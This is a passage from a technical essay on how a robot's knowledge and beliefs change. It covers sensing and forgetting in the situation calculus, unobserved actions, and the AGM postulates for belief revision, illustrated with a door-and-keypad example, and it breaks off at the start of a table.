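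| K(s′, s) | the robot considered s′ possible before the action, |
| Poss(a, s′) | the action is possible in s′, |
| sr(a, s′) = sr(a, s) | and the action gives the same sensing result in s′ as it gives in s. |

The sensing result sr is what the action returns. Looking at the door returns "yes" or "no", and fetching the code returns the code. Actions that only change the world always return the same thing, such as "ok", so the last condition rules nothing out for them.

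*Formalizing sensing actions* (Son and Baral, 2001) turns this into a procedure a program can follow. The program keeps a set of states the world might be in. When the robot acts on the world, the program replaces each state with the one the action would produce from it. When the robot senses something, the program deletes the states that conflict with the result. In both cases it also drops any state in which the action would have been impossible. Update requires replacing states one by one, and learning about an unchanged world requires deleting them, so one procedure handles both halves of the book-and-magazine example.

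It also keeps the robot's knowledge of its own ignorance up to date. Petrick and Levesque (2002), in *Knowledge Equivalence in Combined Action Theories*, note that if K starts with properties such as transitivity, which positive introspection depends on, it keeps them through every sequence of possible actions. So in the model, "I know that I do not know the code" stops being true at the same moment as "I do not know the code".

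The computation this procedure needs grows quickly with the number of facts. Petrick and Levesque compare it with a scheme by Robert Demolombe and Maria del Pilar Pozos Parra that stores two entries for each fluent. For the door, the entries are "the robot knows that the door is open" and "the robot knows that the door is not open". When neither is true, the robot does not know whether the door is open. Each entry has its own successor state axiom. According to the first entry's axiom, the robot knows that the door is open after an action if it has just entered the code, if it has just looked and the door was open, or if it already knew. Petrick and Levesque proved that, under certain restrictions, the robot knows the same individual facts under both approaches after any sequence of actions.

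This scheme works well for the door but not for the code. It can record only that the robot knows a single fact or its negation, so it cannot record that the robot knows "the code is C1 or C2". Without that sentence, the robot cannot conclude that the code is C1 when it learns that the code is not C2.

### When knowledge carries over and when ignorance does

Scherl and Levesque's 1993 paper describes memory as a side effect of their axiom: the robot still knows what it knew before unless something relevant has changed. Suppose the robot knows φ and the action does not affect φ. Every situation it considers possible afterwards comes from one it considered possible before. φ was true in all those earlier situations and the action did not change it, so φ is true in all the new ones, whatever the action reveals.

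The axiom also determines when ignorance persists, and here the condition is more demanding. Let r be the result that action a actually returns in situation s. After the action, the robot still does not know φ if and only if

¬Know( (Poss(a) ∧ sr(a) = r) → φ is true after a, s ).

In words, the robot must not have known before the action that φ would be true afterwards if the action was possible and returned r. It remains ignorant of *whether* φ is true if this condition holds for both φ and ¬φ, which means that φ is true in at least one of the situations that remain possible after the action and false in at least one other.

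If the robot knows the code, it will still know it after looking at the door as long as looking doesn't change the code, but whether it stays ignorant of a code it doesn't know depends on everything else it knows. If it had known that staff always leave doors with code C2 open, for example, it could have inferred from seeing a closed door that the code is C1. A builder therefore cannot write a fixed list of the events that end "I do not know the code". A routine that deletes this record only when a message mentions the code would miss the case of the closed door.

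Ignorance can also end without sensing, if an action has the same outcome in every situation the robot considers possible. If the robot presses a button that leaves the door open whether it was open or closed before, the robot then knows that the door is open.

But an action can also change a fact and leave the ignorance in place. In Son and Baral's example, a robot can flip the lock on a high-security door, which locks the door if it was unlocked and unlocks it if it was locked. If the robot does not know whether the door is locked, it still will not know after flipping the lock, although the lock has certainly changed. Pushing the door opens it if it is unlocked and jams it if it is locked. If the robot knows that the door is closed and not jammed, it may push the door without knowing whether it is locked. After the push, it no longer knows whether the door is jammed, which it knew before.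 If it then looks and sees that the door is open, it learns that the door is not jammed and that it was unlocked when the robot pushed it.

### Counting situations at the keypad

In the example of Rajaratnam and colleagues, the robot looks at the door, fetches the code, opens the door and goes in. Once inside, it no longer needs the code and forgets it.

| Event | Accessible situations | Number | What the robot does not know |
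|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C1 and closed; C1 and open; C2 and closed; C2 and open | 4 | The code, and whether the door is open |
| isopen returns "no" | C1 and closed; C2 and closed | 2 | The code |
| getkey returns C1 | C1 and closed | 1 | Neither |
| usekey | C1 and open | 1 | Neither |
| enter | C1 and open, robot inside | 1 | Neither |
| forget(getkey) | C1 and open, robot inside; C2 and open, robot inside | 2 | The code |

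To determine whether a question is open, a program has to check whether the remaining situations agree on the fact in question, because counting them is not enough. If the robot had fetched the code before looking at the door, it would also have had two situations left, but they would have differed in the door instead of the code.

The robot does not look at the door again after entering the code, because the axiom for Open guarantees that the door is open. A real lock can jam, so a builder who doubts the guarantee should have the robot look again before it drives forward.

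Everything in the table also depends on the four initial situations. Rajaratnam and colleagues point out that the initial situations determine which facts the robot can ever learn or forget. Suppose the builder listed only C1 and C2, and the database returns C3. No situations remain. Because the robot knows whatever is true in all remaining situations, it now "knows" every sentence, including that the door is both open and closed. Scherl and Levesque rule this out by assuming that the actual situation is always one of the accessible ones, but a builder cannot guarantee that.

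Shapiro and colleagues allow for surprises by giving each initial situation a plausibility. The agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible situations still accessible. The builder could include situations in which the code is C3 and rank them as less plausible than the others. The robot would then believe that the code is C1 or C2 until the database returned C3, and afterwards would believe that the code is C3. The entry "the code is C1 or C2" would therefore be something the robot believes and might have to give up, rather than something it knows.

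### When a successful action ends ignorance by mistake

The condition Poss(a, s′) in the axiom can end ignorance when it should not. Suppose that the door is in fact open and that the robot, which does not know this, drives forward and enters the room. By the axiom for entering, this is possible only if the door is open. The two situations with a closed door therefore have no successor, and the count falls from four to two. The door is open in both, so the robot "knows" that the door was open without having sensed anything. (Rajaratnam and colleagues, who discuss the problem, wrote "closed" at this point, but their axioms imply "open".)

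The robot in this model concludes that the door was open only because the formula for the next situation assumes success. A person who walks through a doorway with closed eyes does know that the door was open, but Rajaratnam and colleagues point out that this person has sensed a good deal, for example by not feeling the pain of hitting the door. A robot with a bump sensor would have similar evidence, but the model includes no such sensor.

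They fix this by writing every precondition in terms of what the robot knows, and they call these *known preconditions*. The robot can go in only if it knows that the door is open and that it is still outside. To enter the code, it has to know the code and know that the door is closed.

The repair works because of introspection. If the robot knows that the door is open, it knows that it knows this, so entering is possible in every situation it considers possible. The condition Poss(a, s′) then removes none of those situations, and the robot learns nothing merely from acting.

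The drawback is that the robot may no longer try an action to see whether it works. If it does not know whether the door is open, it cannot drive gently at the door to find out, because driving in now requires that knowledge. Vaezian's thesis suggests another approach, in which do(a, s) is the situation after *attempting* the action, and the attempt may fail. All four situations then remain possible after the robot tries to enter. In the two with an open door it is now inside, and in the two with a closed door it is still in the corridor. It does not yet know whether the door was open or where it is, but it learns both when it checks its position. I expect most builders would find this closer to how robots work, since motors slip and doors stick, but it requires a sensing step after every action that might fail.

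Pushing the door to see whether it moves causes a related difficulty, because the push may change the very thing the robot wants to know. Vaezian describes Scherl and Levesque's policy of splitting such actions in two. Opening a bag and seeing what is in it becomes two actions, opening the bag and then looking inside. A robot that pushes the door and then looks learns whether the door is open now. It can work out whether the door was open before the push only if it knows what a push does to a closed door.

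### Events that the robot does not see

Scherl and Levesque's axiom has the same action a on both sides, so any action that occurs in the actual situation also occurs in every situation the robot considers possible. Kelly and Pearce (2015) point out in *Asynchronous Knowledge with Hidden Actions in the Situation Calculus* that this makes every action public, meaning that every agent knows of each action that occurs.

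Suppose the robot sees that the door is closed and drives round the corner, and a guard then opens the door. If the guard's action goes into the formula like any other, the guard opens the door in every accessible situation too. The robot then "knows" that the door is open even though it is round the corner, which is a spurious change. If the robot's program applies the axiom only to actions it has seen, the robot goes on "knowing" that the door is closed, which is a missed change.

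Kelly and Pearce instead define knowledge in terms of an agent's *view*, the history of what it has observed. The agent knows φ if φ is true in every situation that matches its view. Once the robot has turned the corner, its view matches situations in which the guard has done nothing, has opened the door, has opened and closed it again, and so on without limit. The robot therefore does not know whether the door is open.

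This is hard to compute because there is no limit on the number of hidden actions, so a proof that φ is still true has to cover sequences of every length. Kelly and Pearce use what they call a *persistence condition*, which states what must be true now for φ to stay true through any sequence of hidden actions. The program works out what would keep φ true after one more hidden action, adds that to the requirement, and repeats until the requirement stops changing.

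The main example is two hunters, Ann and Bob, who are looking for a monster called a Wumpus in a dungeon. They see each other's actions when they are in the same room and hear them when they are in adjacent rooms, but have no other way to stay synchronized. The Wumpus never moves, and if somebody shoots it, everyone in the dungeon hears it scream. So if Ann finds out where the Wumpus is, she can keep that knowledge however long she is alone. She can also go on knowing that nobody has shot it, because she would have heard the scream. But once Bob is out of earshot, she no longer knows which room he is in, since he may have moved.

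Under the strict version of this account, if anyone can open any door unseen, the robot stops knowing that a door is closed as soon as it stops watching, even if the chance that somebody touches the door in the next second is tiny. The builder can soften this by limiting which hidden actions are possible. For example, if only the technician can reset the keypad and every reset sends the robot a message, the robot can keep its knowledge of the code for as long as its connection works and no message has come. McCarthy thought this kind of "I would notice" reasoning would be useful to a machine, though here it is only as reliable as the connection.

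Events that a robot does not observe leave its records of ignorance true. If the robot does not know whether a door is open and a guard opens it out of sight, the robot still does not know. After the robot has been away, a builder would therefore first recheck its stored facts about doors and codes, which unseen events may have made false. The records of ignorance need checking against the messages and sensor readings that the robot has received.

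### When forgetting brings ignorance back

A builder may want a robot to forget something it knows. Rajaratnam and colleagues give limited memory and security as reasons, since some payment protocols forbid vendors from keeping customers' card details. Forgetting has an effect similar to that of contraction, the AGM operation of giving up a belief without adopting its negation.

Two relations between situations, W and K, make forgetting possible. W relates the robot's situation to every situation that fits the actions so far, whatever its sensors have returned. K relates it only to those that no sensing action has ruled out. The action forget(getkey) restores to K the situations that only getkey had ruled out. At the keypad, this brings back the situation with C2, and the count goes from one to two. The robot still knows that it fetched a code, because that action is part of its history,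 but it no longer knows which code it got.

Rajaratnam and colleagues prove that forgetting a sensing action leaves the robot not knowing whether φ under these conditions:

1. Before the robot sensed φ, W included a situation in which φ was true and one in which it was false. They call such a fact *contingent*.
2. The sensing action changed only the robot's knowledge, and φ was still contingent afterwards.
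3. No action between the sensing and the forgetting could change φ, affected whether the robot knew φ, or stopped φ from being contingent.

The code meets all three. Entering the code and going into the room do not change it, and both actions are equally possible with C1 and C2.

The state of the door does not meet these conditions. If the robot performs forget(isopen) immediately after looking at the door, it again considers four situations possible. But once it has entered the code, forget(isopen) has no effect. The robot could enter the code only if the door was closed, so the situations in which the door was open at the start have no successors to restore. The robot would have to forget that it entered the code, and this kind of forgetting does not change the record of past actions.

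For the same reason, the robot can retain some consequences of what it forgets. Rajaratnam and colleagues consider a robot that had also thought there might be no code. After using the code and forgetting it, the robot still knows that the door has a code, because otherwise it could not have entered one. A security policy that requires the robot to lose every trace of a secret must therefore also cover what the robot did with the secret.

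Their conditions do not quite cover a robot that learns the code from a second source. Suppose the robot fetches the code from the database and then asks the technician, who confirms that it is C1. Asking changes neither the code nor whether the robot knows it, so on a literal reading it passes the third condition. But forget(getkey) cancels only what the database ruled out, so the technician's answer still rules out C2 and the robot still knows the code. The builder has to make the robot forget every action that supplied the code, which requires a record of where each entry came from.

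Under the same conditions, the robot knows in advance that it will know the code after fetching it and will not know it after forgetting it. A planner can therefore put the forgetting step after the last step that needs the code. If the robot has forgotten the code and the door locks behind it when it leaves, it will have to fetch the code again, so it should not forget a code that it cannot get back.

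### What each kind of event may do

The table applies to a record of the form "I do not know whether X", where X is a fact about the world such as "the door is open" or "the code is C1".

| Event | What it may do to "I do not know whether X" |
|---|---|
| The robot senses something, or hears a report about an unchanged world | Ends it if all the situations that fit the result agree on X, even if the result does not mention X. Pure sensing cannot create it. |
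| An action makes X true (or false) in every situation that the robot considers possible | Ends it without any sensing, provided the action cannot fail. |
| An action reverses X, as flipping a lock does | Leaves it in place, although X has changed. |
| An action affects X in a way that depends on something the robot does not know | Can create it where the robot knew X before. |
| An action has nothing to do with X and returns nothing informative | Leaves it in place. |
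| The robot carries out an action that requires X | Should not end it. The robot must have known X beforehand or must sense that the action succeeded. |
| Somebody does something that the robot cannot observe | Cannot end it. The possibility of such an event can create it. |
| The robot forgets the result of a sensing action | Restores it if X could still have been otherwise given everything the robot has done, and no other source settles X. |
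| The robot infers X from what it already has in memory | Removes the record, which was mistaken if "know" covers everything that follows from memory. |

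## Revising beliefs about the world with the AGM postulates

Suppose the robot looked at the door in poor light and stored "the door is closed". The technician now tells it that the door has been open all morning. The world has not changed, so this calls for revision rather than update. The robot has to accept the new information, give up "the door is closed", and decide which other beliefs to change.

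Most work on this problem builds on AGM, a theory that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Its postulates are conditions that any rational method of revision should meet. Many methods meet them, so a builder can use the postulates to check a revision routine but still has to choose one.

K is the robot's belief set and contains only sentences about things in the world, such as doors, codes and alarms. Beliefs about the robot's own beliefs cause separate problems. Cn(X) is the set of all sentences that follow from X. Expansion, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), adds p and removes nothing. K \* p is revision by p.

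### The eight postulates

Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020), in *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision*, give the standard list, which has the symbols below.

| Postulate | In symbols | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Closure | K \* p = Cn(K \* p) | Holding beliefs without being committed to what follows from them |
| 2. Success | p ∈ K \* p | Rejecting the news |
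| 3. Inclusion | K \* p ⊆ K + p | Adopting a belief that does not follow from the old beliefs and the news |
| 4. Preservation | If ¬p ∉ K, then K + p ⊆ K \* p | Giving up an old belief when the news is consistent with K |
| 5. Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K \* p | Ending in contradiction because of news that could be true |
| 6. Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, K \* p = K \* q | Letting the wording of the news affect the result |
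| 7. Superexpansion | K \* (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K \* p) + q | Concluding more from "p and q" than from revising by p and then adding q |
| 8. Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K \* p, then (K \* p) + q ⊆ K \* (p ∧ q) | Concluding less from "p and q" than from revising by p and then adding q, when q is consistent with the result of revising by p |

Postulates 7 and 8 compare receiving a message whole with receiving it in parts. If the robot would still consider it possible that the code is C1 after learning that the door is open, then revising by "the door is open and the code is C1" must have the same result as revising by "the door is open" and then adding "the code is C1". *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) points out that inclusion and preservation are special cases of these two postulates, in which the first part of the message is a sentence that is always true.

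### Giving up a belief without replacing it

If the technician tells the robot only that it should not rely on its earlier look at the door, the robot should give up "the door is closed" without adopting "the door is open". This is contraction, written K ÷ p. Revision can be built from it with the Levi identity, named after Isaac Levi:

K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To learn that the door is open, the robot first gives up "the door is closed" and then adds "the door is open".

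AGM has six basic postulates for contraction. The result must be closed under consequence, must not contain p unless p is a logical truth, and must not contain anything new. If the robot did not believe p, nothing changes, and the wording of p makes no difference. The sixth postulate, recovery, is the most disputed:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

The recovery postulate requires that if an agent gives up p and then adds p again, all its old beliefs come back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and gives up the belief that she had a child. A reliable source then says that she did have a child. Recovery requires the person to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although the only source for this was the novel.

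This happens because the belief set is closed under logical consequence. "She had a son" implies "if she had a child, she had a son", so the set also contains the conditional. Recovery requires the contraction to keep the conditional, so a reader who comes to believe again that she had a child must also believe again that she had a son. A memory that stores a plain list of entries avoids the problem. If the entries are "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", the program deletes both to give up "she had a child". The conditional was never an entry, so adding "she had a child" again does not restore "she had a son".

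The dispute has little effect on revision. Rott notes in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that what recovery preserves makes no difference when contraction is only a step in the Levi identity. When the robot gives up "the door is closed", recovery preserves conditionals of the form "if the door is closed, then …". The robot would have these anyway once it adds "the door is open", which entails them.

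### Ranking the possible worlds

To choose what to give up, a program can use a plausibility ranking, which assigns a number to each possible world. The worlds that fit the robot's beliefs have rank 0, and less plausible worlds have higher numbers. The robot revises by p as follows:

K \* p = the sentences that are true in all the lowest-ranked worlds where p is true

Katsuno and Mendelzon proved in 1991 that, for a language with finitely many basic facts, a method satisfies all eight postulates if and only if each belief set has a ranking that produces its revisions by this procedure. Only the order of the worlds matters, not the size of the gaps between the numbers. Adam Grove had described the same structure in 1988 as a system of spheres around the worlds that fit the agent's beliefs.

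If p is true in at least one rank 0 world, the robot only has to rule out the rank 0 worlds where p is false. If p is false in all of them, the robot has to move to worlds it had considered less plausible, and its new beliefs depend on which worlds where p is true have the lowest rank.

### When the news is consistent with the robot's beliefs

If K does not contain ¬p, inclusion and preservation imply that K \* p = K + p, so every old belief stays. The revision then settles an open question q only if K already contained "if p, then q" or "if p, then not q".

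Suppose the robot has no opinion about the door, believes that the code is C1 or C2, and then learns that the door is open. It must keep its belief about the code and remain undecided about which code is right. But if it already believed, for example, that staff leave this door open only when the code is C2, it can conclude that the code is C2. That change is not spurious, because it follows validly from what the robot believed and learned.

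When news is consistent with what the robot already believes, AGM rules out spurious changes in its beliefs about the world. This guarantee applies only to what a revision routine does with a message, so it does not cover changes caused by a disk fault or by a routine that shortens old entries.

Preservation can also require the robot to keep a belief that it no longer has reason to hold. If the technician says that the camera was faulty, the robot must still believe "the door is closed" because the two statements are consistent, even if the camera was its only evidence. To avoid this error, the robot needs a record of its reasons for each belief.

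### When the news contradicts them

Now suppose the robot believes the door is closed and learns that it is open. K + p contains a contradiction and therefore every sentence, so inclusion no longer limits what the robot may believe after the revision. Preservation applies only when ¬p is not in K, so it no longer requires the robot to keep any of its old beliefs.

To see what can go wrong, take a fire alarm in another building that has nothing to do with the door. With two facts, there are four worlds. Both of these rankings satisfy all eight postulates:

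| World | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Door closed, alarm working | 0 | 0 |
| Door closed, alarm broken | 1 | 0 |
| Door open, alarm working | 1 | 1 |
| Door open, alarm broken | 1 | 2 |

Under ranking A, the robot believes that the door is closed and that the alarm works. The lowest-ranked worlds with an open door are those in the last two rows, both with rank 1. The alarm works in only one of them, so when the robot learns that the door is open, it stops believing that the alarm works.

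Under ranking B, the robot believes that the door is closed and has no opinion about the alarm. The lowest-ranked world with an open door is the one where the alarm works, so when the robot learns that the door is open, it also comes to believe that the alarm works, although nobody has mentioned the alarm.

Whether these changes are spurious depends on why the worlds have those ranks. If staff leave the door open only after they have tested the alarm, ranking B expresses a sensible default. If the ranks are an accident of how somebody wrote the program, the new belief is spurious. The postulates treat both cases alike. According to Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, AGM gives limited guidance on how to obtain such rankings from users, data or experts. They add that exact revision is too slow in the worst case for large applications.

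Ranking A is an example of a general problem. A builder can give rank 0 to the worlds that fit the robot's beliefs and rank 1 to all others. The robot behaves well as long as each message is consistent with its beliefs. But the first time a message contradicts them, all the worlds where the message is true are tied at rank 1, so the robot keeps only the message and its consequences. If the technician corrects it about one door, it loses the code, its map of the building and the technician's name. This revision satisfies all eight postulates, because it comes from a ranking of the required kind. A builder who tests a revision routine only against the postulates can therefore approve one that erases almost all of the robot's beliefs.

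### Why AGM is not a theory of minimal change

Rott argued that AGM does not follow the principle of minimal change, under which an agent gives up as little as possible. Many descriptions of AGM present it as a theory of minimal change, and Rott collected examples from leading researchers, himself included.

Part of his argument is that "as little as possible" is hard to define for closed belief sets. Suppose the robot believes that the door is closed and the alarm works, and then learns that the door is open. Compare two possible results:

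- Result 1 contains "the door is open" and its consequences.
- Result 2 also contains "the alarm works".

Result 2 is not closer to the old beliefs than result 1, even though it keeps "the alarm works", which result 1 loses. Result 2 also adds "the door is open and the alarm works", which is in neither the old set nor result 1. Each result therefore differs from the old set on a sentence where the other does not. Rott proved that whenever the news contradicts the old beliefs, the same is true of any two different results that are closed, consistent and contain the news, so neither set of differences includes the other.

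A natural reply is to count only losses, since a builder may care more about keeping old beliefs than about avoiding new ones. The consequences are worse. A robot that believes "the door is closed" is also committed to these two sentences, whatever it thinks about the code:

- The door is closed or the code is C1.
- The door is closed or the code is not C1.

Together, the two sentences imply that the door is closed, so the robot cannot keep both when it learns that the door is open. If it gives up no more than it has to, it keeps one of them. From that sentence and "the door is open", it can infer an answer to the question about the code. The same happens with every other open question, so a single correction leaves the robot with an opinion about everything. Alchourrón and Makinson described this effect in 1982. AGM avoids it by allowing several equally good ways of giving up beliefs and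 keeping only the beliefs that all of them preserve.

The robot that forgets everything ranks all the worlds outside its belief set as tied, while the robot with an opinion about everything ranks them with no ties. The postulates allow both extremes, so most of the protection against spurious change has to come from the builder's choice of ranking.

Rott also criticised the slogan that an agent should give up its least entrenched beliefs, meaning those it would give up most readily. A belief is more entrenched the higher the rank of the lowest-ranked world where it is false. Suppose the four worlds, in the order of the table above, have ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3. "The alarm works" is first false at rank 1, and "if the alarm works, the door is closed" is first false at rank 2. Together they imply that the door is closed. If the robot learns that the door is open, then under the slogan it should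 drop "the alarm works". But AGM's method moves the robot to the lowest-ranked world with an open door, where the alarm works, so it keeps this belief and drops the more entrenched conditional. Rott takes this as evidence against the slogan rather than against AGM's method.

### Revising only the topic that the news concerns

Rohit Parikh (1999) proposed a direct remedy for the problem with the alarm in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*. He divides an agent's beliefs into unrelated topics and requires that a revision may change only beliefs on topics the new information concerns.

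He defines a topic by vocabulary. A belief set splits into two topics if it consists of the consequences of two sentences, A and B, that have no basic facts in common. Suppose the robot believes that the door is closed, that the alarm works and that the code is C1 or C2. Its beliefs split into three topics: the door, the alarm and the code. C1 and C2 belong to the same topic because "C1 or C2" connects them. Parikh proved that every belief set has exactly one finest division of this kind. His condition, called axiom P, is:

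If K = Cn({A, B}), where A and B have no basic facts in common, and p uses only the vocabulary of A's topic, then K \* p = (Cn(A) \*′ p) + B

Here \*′ is revision within A's topic. If the robot learns that the door is open, it revises its beliefs about the door and then adds its other beliefs back unchanged. This rules out ranking A, which drops the belief about the alarm. It also rules out ranking B, because the robot must not gain beliefs about another topic on which it had none.

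If the news contradicts the old beliefs on the affected topics, Parikh's simplest procedure replaces all of those beliefs with the news. This is still crude. If the technician says "the door is open and the code is not C1", the message is about both the door and the code, so the robot drops "the code is C1 or C2" and cannot conclude that the code is C2. Parikh notes that a builder can use a better method within the affected topics.

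One such method, proposed by Mukesh Dalal in 1988, ranks each world by the number of basic facts on which it differs from the nearest world that fits the robot's beliefs. For a robot that believes the door is closed and the alarm works, the four worlds have these ranks:

| World | Differences | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Door closed, alarm working | None | 0 |
| Door closed, alarm broken | Alarm | 1 |
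| Door open, alarm working | Door | 1 |
| Door open, alarm broken | Door and alarm | 2 |

If the robot learns that the door is open, it keeps its belief about the alarm. Parikh left out AGM postulates 7 and 8 because he found no strong intuitive reason for them. But according to Aravanis and colleagues, Dalal's method satisfies all eight postulates as well as Parikh's relevance condition, so a builder does not have to choose between relevance and postulates 7 and 8.

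Dividing beliefs into topics also saves computation. If a large memory consists of many small topics, the program needs to revise only a small part of it after a message about one topic.

The method can revise the same belief set differently, depending on which facts the builder treats as basic. In Parikh's example, his two children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to a film together, and he believes that neither is home. He then finds Uma at home. If the basic facts are "Uma is home" and "Vikram is home", he should go on believing that Vikram is out. If they are "Uma is home" and "the children are both home or both out", he should conclude that Vikram is home too.

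The robot has the same problem if a bell rings exactly when the door is open. While the robot believes that the door is closed and the bell is silent, "the bell rings if and only if the door is open" follows from those beliefs. Writing this rule into memory therefore adds nothing to the belief set, and with "door" and "bell" as the basic facts, Parikh's condition treats them as unrelated. When the robot learns that the door is open, it keeps "the bell is silent" and gives up the rule. A builder who wants the robot to keep the rule has to mark it as more than an ordinary belief or choose basic facts that express it.

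### Revising more than once

A ranking determines what the robot believes after one message. The robot needs a new ranking to handle the next message, and the AGM postulates put very few constraints on it. Suppose the robot believes that the door is closed and the alarm works. It is told that the door is open, and it keeps its belief about the alarm. Then it is told that the door was closed after all. The postulates allow it to stop believing that the alarm works, because the ranking it uses after the first message need not depend on the original one.

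To prevent this, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) proposed four more postulates in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*. They apply to a belief state S, which includes a ranking as well as the beliefs it produces. Here p is the earlier message and q is the later one.

| Postulate | Requirement on beliefs | Requirement on the ranking when the robot learns p |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q implies p, then S \* p \* q gives the same beliefs as S \* q | Keep the order among worlds where p is true |
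| DP2 | If q implies ¬p, then S \* p \* q gives the same beliefs as S \* q | Keep the order among worlds where p is false |
| DP3 | If the robot would believe p after S \* q, it believes p after S \* p \* q | If a world with p was more plausible than one without p, it stays more plausible |
| DP4 | If the robot would not believe ¬p after S \* q, it does not believe ¬p after S \* p \* q | If a world with p was at least as plausible as one without p, it stays at least as plausible |

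DP2 applies to the example because "the door is closed" contradicts "the door is open". The robot must therefore end with the beliefs it would have had if only the later message had arrived. It believed that message from the start, so it returns to its original beliefs, including the one about the alarm.

However, the four postulates still allow some spurious changes. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, an observer sees an animal that looks like a bird, sees as it comes closer that it is red, and then learns from an expert that it is not a bird. The observer should presumably still believe that it is red. In the corresponding door example, a robot believes the door is closed and has no opinion about the alarm. It learns that the alarm works, and then that the door is open.

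This table shows two ways of changing the ranking after the message about the alarm. Natural revision, proposed by Craig Boutilier, moves the most plausible worlds that fit the news to rank 0 and keeps the order of all the others. Wolfgang Spohn's method also uses a number d, here 1, for how firmly the robot accepts the news. It lowers all the worlds that fit the news by the same amount, so that the most plausible of them has rank 0. It then shifts all the other worlds by a single amount, so that the most plausible of those has rank d.

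| World | At the start | After "the alarm works", by natural revision | After "the alarm works", by Spohn's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door closed, alarm working | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door closed, alarm broken | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Door open, alarm working | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Door open, alarm broken | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases, the robot now believes that the door is closed and the alarm works. Suppose it then learns that the door is open. Under natural revision, the robot loses its new belief that the alarm works, because the two worlds with an open door are tied at rank 2. Under Spohn's method, it keeps that belief, because the open-door world with a working alarm has the lower rank.

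Both changes satisfy DP1 to DP4. To exclude the bad one, Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher added an independence postulate: if the robot would not believe ¬p after S \* q, then it must believe p after S \* p \* q. In *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2006), Booth and Meyer also argue that a revision should not completely ignore the message before the latest one.

An example from Rott, applied here to the keypad, shows that natural revision can also make the robot believe something that an earlier message ruled out. The robot believes that the code is C1 or C2, so these have rank 0 and any other code has rank 1. It learns that the code is not C1. C2 stays at 0, C1 moves to 1 and the other codes move to 2. It then learns that the code is not C2 either. The lowest-ranked remaining world has C1 as the code, so the robot believes that the code is C1, although the previous message ruled this out.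 Under Spohn's method with a firmness of 2, it would conclude that the code is neither.

Darwiche and Pearl's postulates conflict with Parikh's condition. Suppose the robot believes that the door is closed and the alarm works. The technician says, "The door is open and the alarm works." A guard then says that the alarm is broken.

- By Parikh's condition, the guard's message concerns only the alarm, so the robot should go on believing that the door is open.
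- By DP2, the guard's message contradicts the technician's message as a whole, so the robot should have the beliefs it would have had if only the guard had spoken. It should therefore go back to believing that the door is closed.

Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki reported the first conflict of this kind in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision*. Aravanis and colleagues later proved that no revision method that satisfies the AGM postulates can always satisfy Parikh's condition together with even one of Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates. They suggest that Darwiche and Pearl's examples are often really about relevance. A robot that follows Parikh's condition keeps its belief about the alarm through any number of corrections about the door, without a special rule for repeated revision.

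In the guard example, Parikh's condition gives the better answer, because nobody has withdrawn the claim that the door is open. A builder can avoid this conflict by storing the technician's message as two separate sentences. If the robot starts with Dalal's ranking and applies Spohn's method to each sentence, it then keeps "the door is open" when the guard speaks. Splitting the message is not an option for one such as "either the door is open or the alarm is broken", which the program cannot divide into separate facts.

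### News that the robot should not believe

The success postulate requires the robot to believe whatever it is told. If a visitor jokes that the code is C9, the robot must believe it and give up "the code is C1 or C2". If a faulty sensor reports that the door is both open and closed, success and closure together require the robot to believe every sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success the most controversial of the six basic postulates.

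The usual reply is non-prioritized revision, in which news does not automatically take priority over old beliefs. There are several versions:

- In *screened revision*, the builder marks some beliefs as a protected core. The robot rejects news that contradicts the core, and otherwise revises without giving up any part of it. If "the code is C1 or C2" is in the core, the visitor's joke has no effect.
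- In *credibility-limited revision*, the builder specifies which sentences are credible. The robot revises by these in the ordinary way and leaves its beliefs unchanged when it receives any other sentence.
- In *semi-revision*, the robot compares the news with the beliefs it contradicts and keeps whichever has more value as information.
- In *selective revision*, the robot can accept part of a message. A function f turns the message p into something that follows from it, and the robot revises by f(p). From "the code is C9 and the door is open", it might accept only that the door is open.

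These methods can cause missed changes. If the manufacturer delivered the keypad with code C3, a robot whose protected core includes "the code is C1 or C2" will reject the correct code every time. The core should therefore contain only beliefs that nobody expects to correct, such as "a door is not both open and closed".

They also do not solve the problem with contradictory news. Once the robot accepts "the door is open", it still has to choose which other beliefs to keep, and a poor ranking will make it drop its belief about the alarm.

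The builder can also keep the success postulate but change what the robot takes as new information. When the visitor speaks, the robot can add "the visitor said that the code is C9", which it has good reason to believe, and decide separately whether the code is C9. This preserves the evidence even if the robot does not believe the visitor, but the builder has to supply rules for when to trust a report.

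A rejected report should usually still affect how plausible the robot finds the claim, because several people may report the same thing. The encyclopedia describes *improvement* operations, proposed by Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, which make a sentence more plausible without necessarily making the agent believe it. For example, each report that the code is C3 could lower the rank of the worlds with that code by one, so the robot accepts C3 after enough reports. The builder should count only independent reports, since a visitor who repeats the same mistake four times has not given four pieces of evidence.

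## Why the AGM postulates fail for beliefs about one's own ignorance

So far the belief set has contained only sentences about doors, codes and alarms. If the builder adds "I do not believe that the code is C1", the AGM preservation postulate requires the robot to keep that sentence, like any other, even after the technician says that the code is C1.

*Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* points out that AGM deals only with beliefs about the world as it was before a message arrived. It leaves out the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs, and even the fact that someone has just told the agent something. But a robot that stores records of its ignorance needs a rule for revising them, and the obvious choice is to apply the same postulates to everything in memory.

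### How one harmless message leads to a contradiction

Let p be "the code is C1", and write Bp for "I believe that p". The robot, which has positive and negative introspection, has no opinion about p. It then learns p.

| Step | When | What the belief set contains | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
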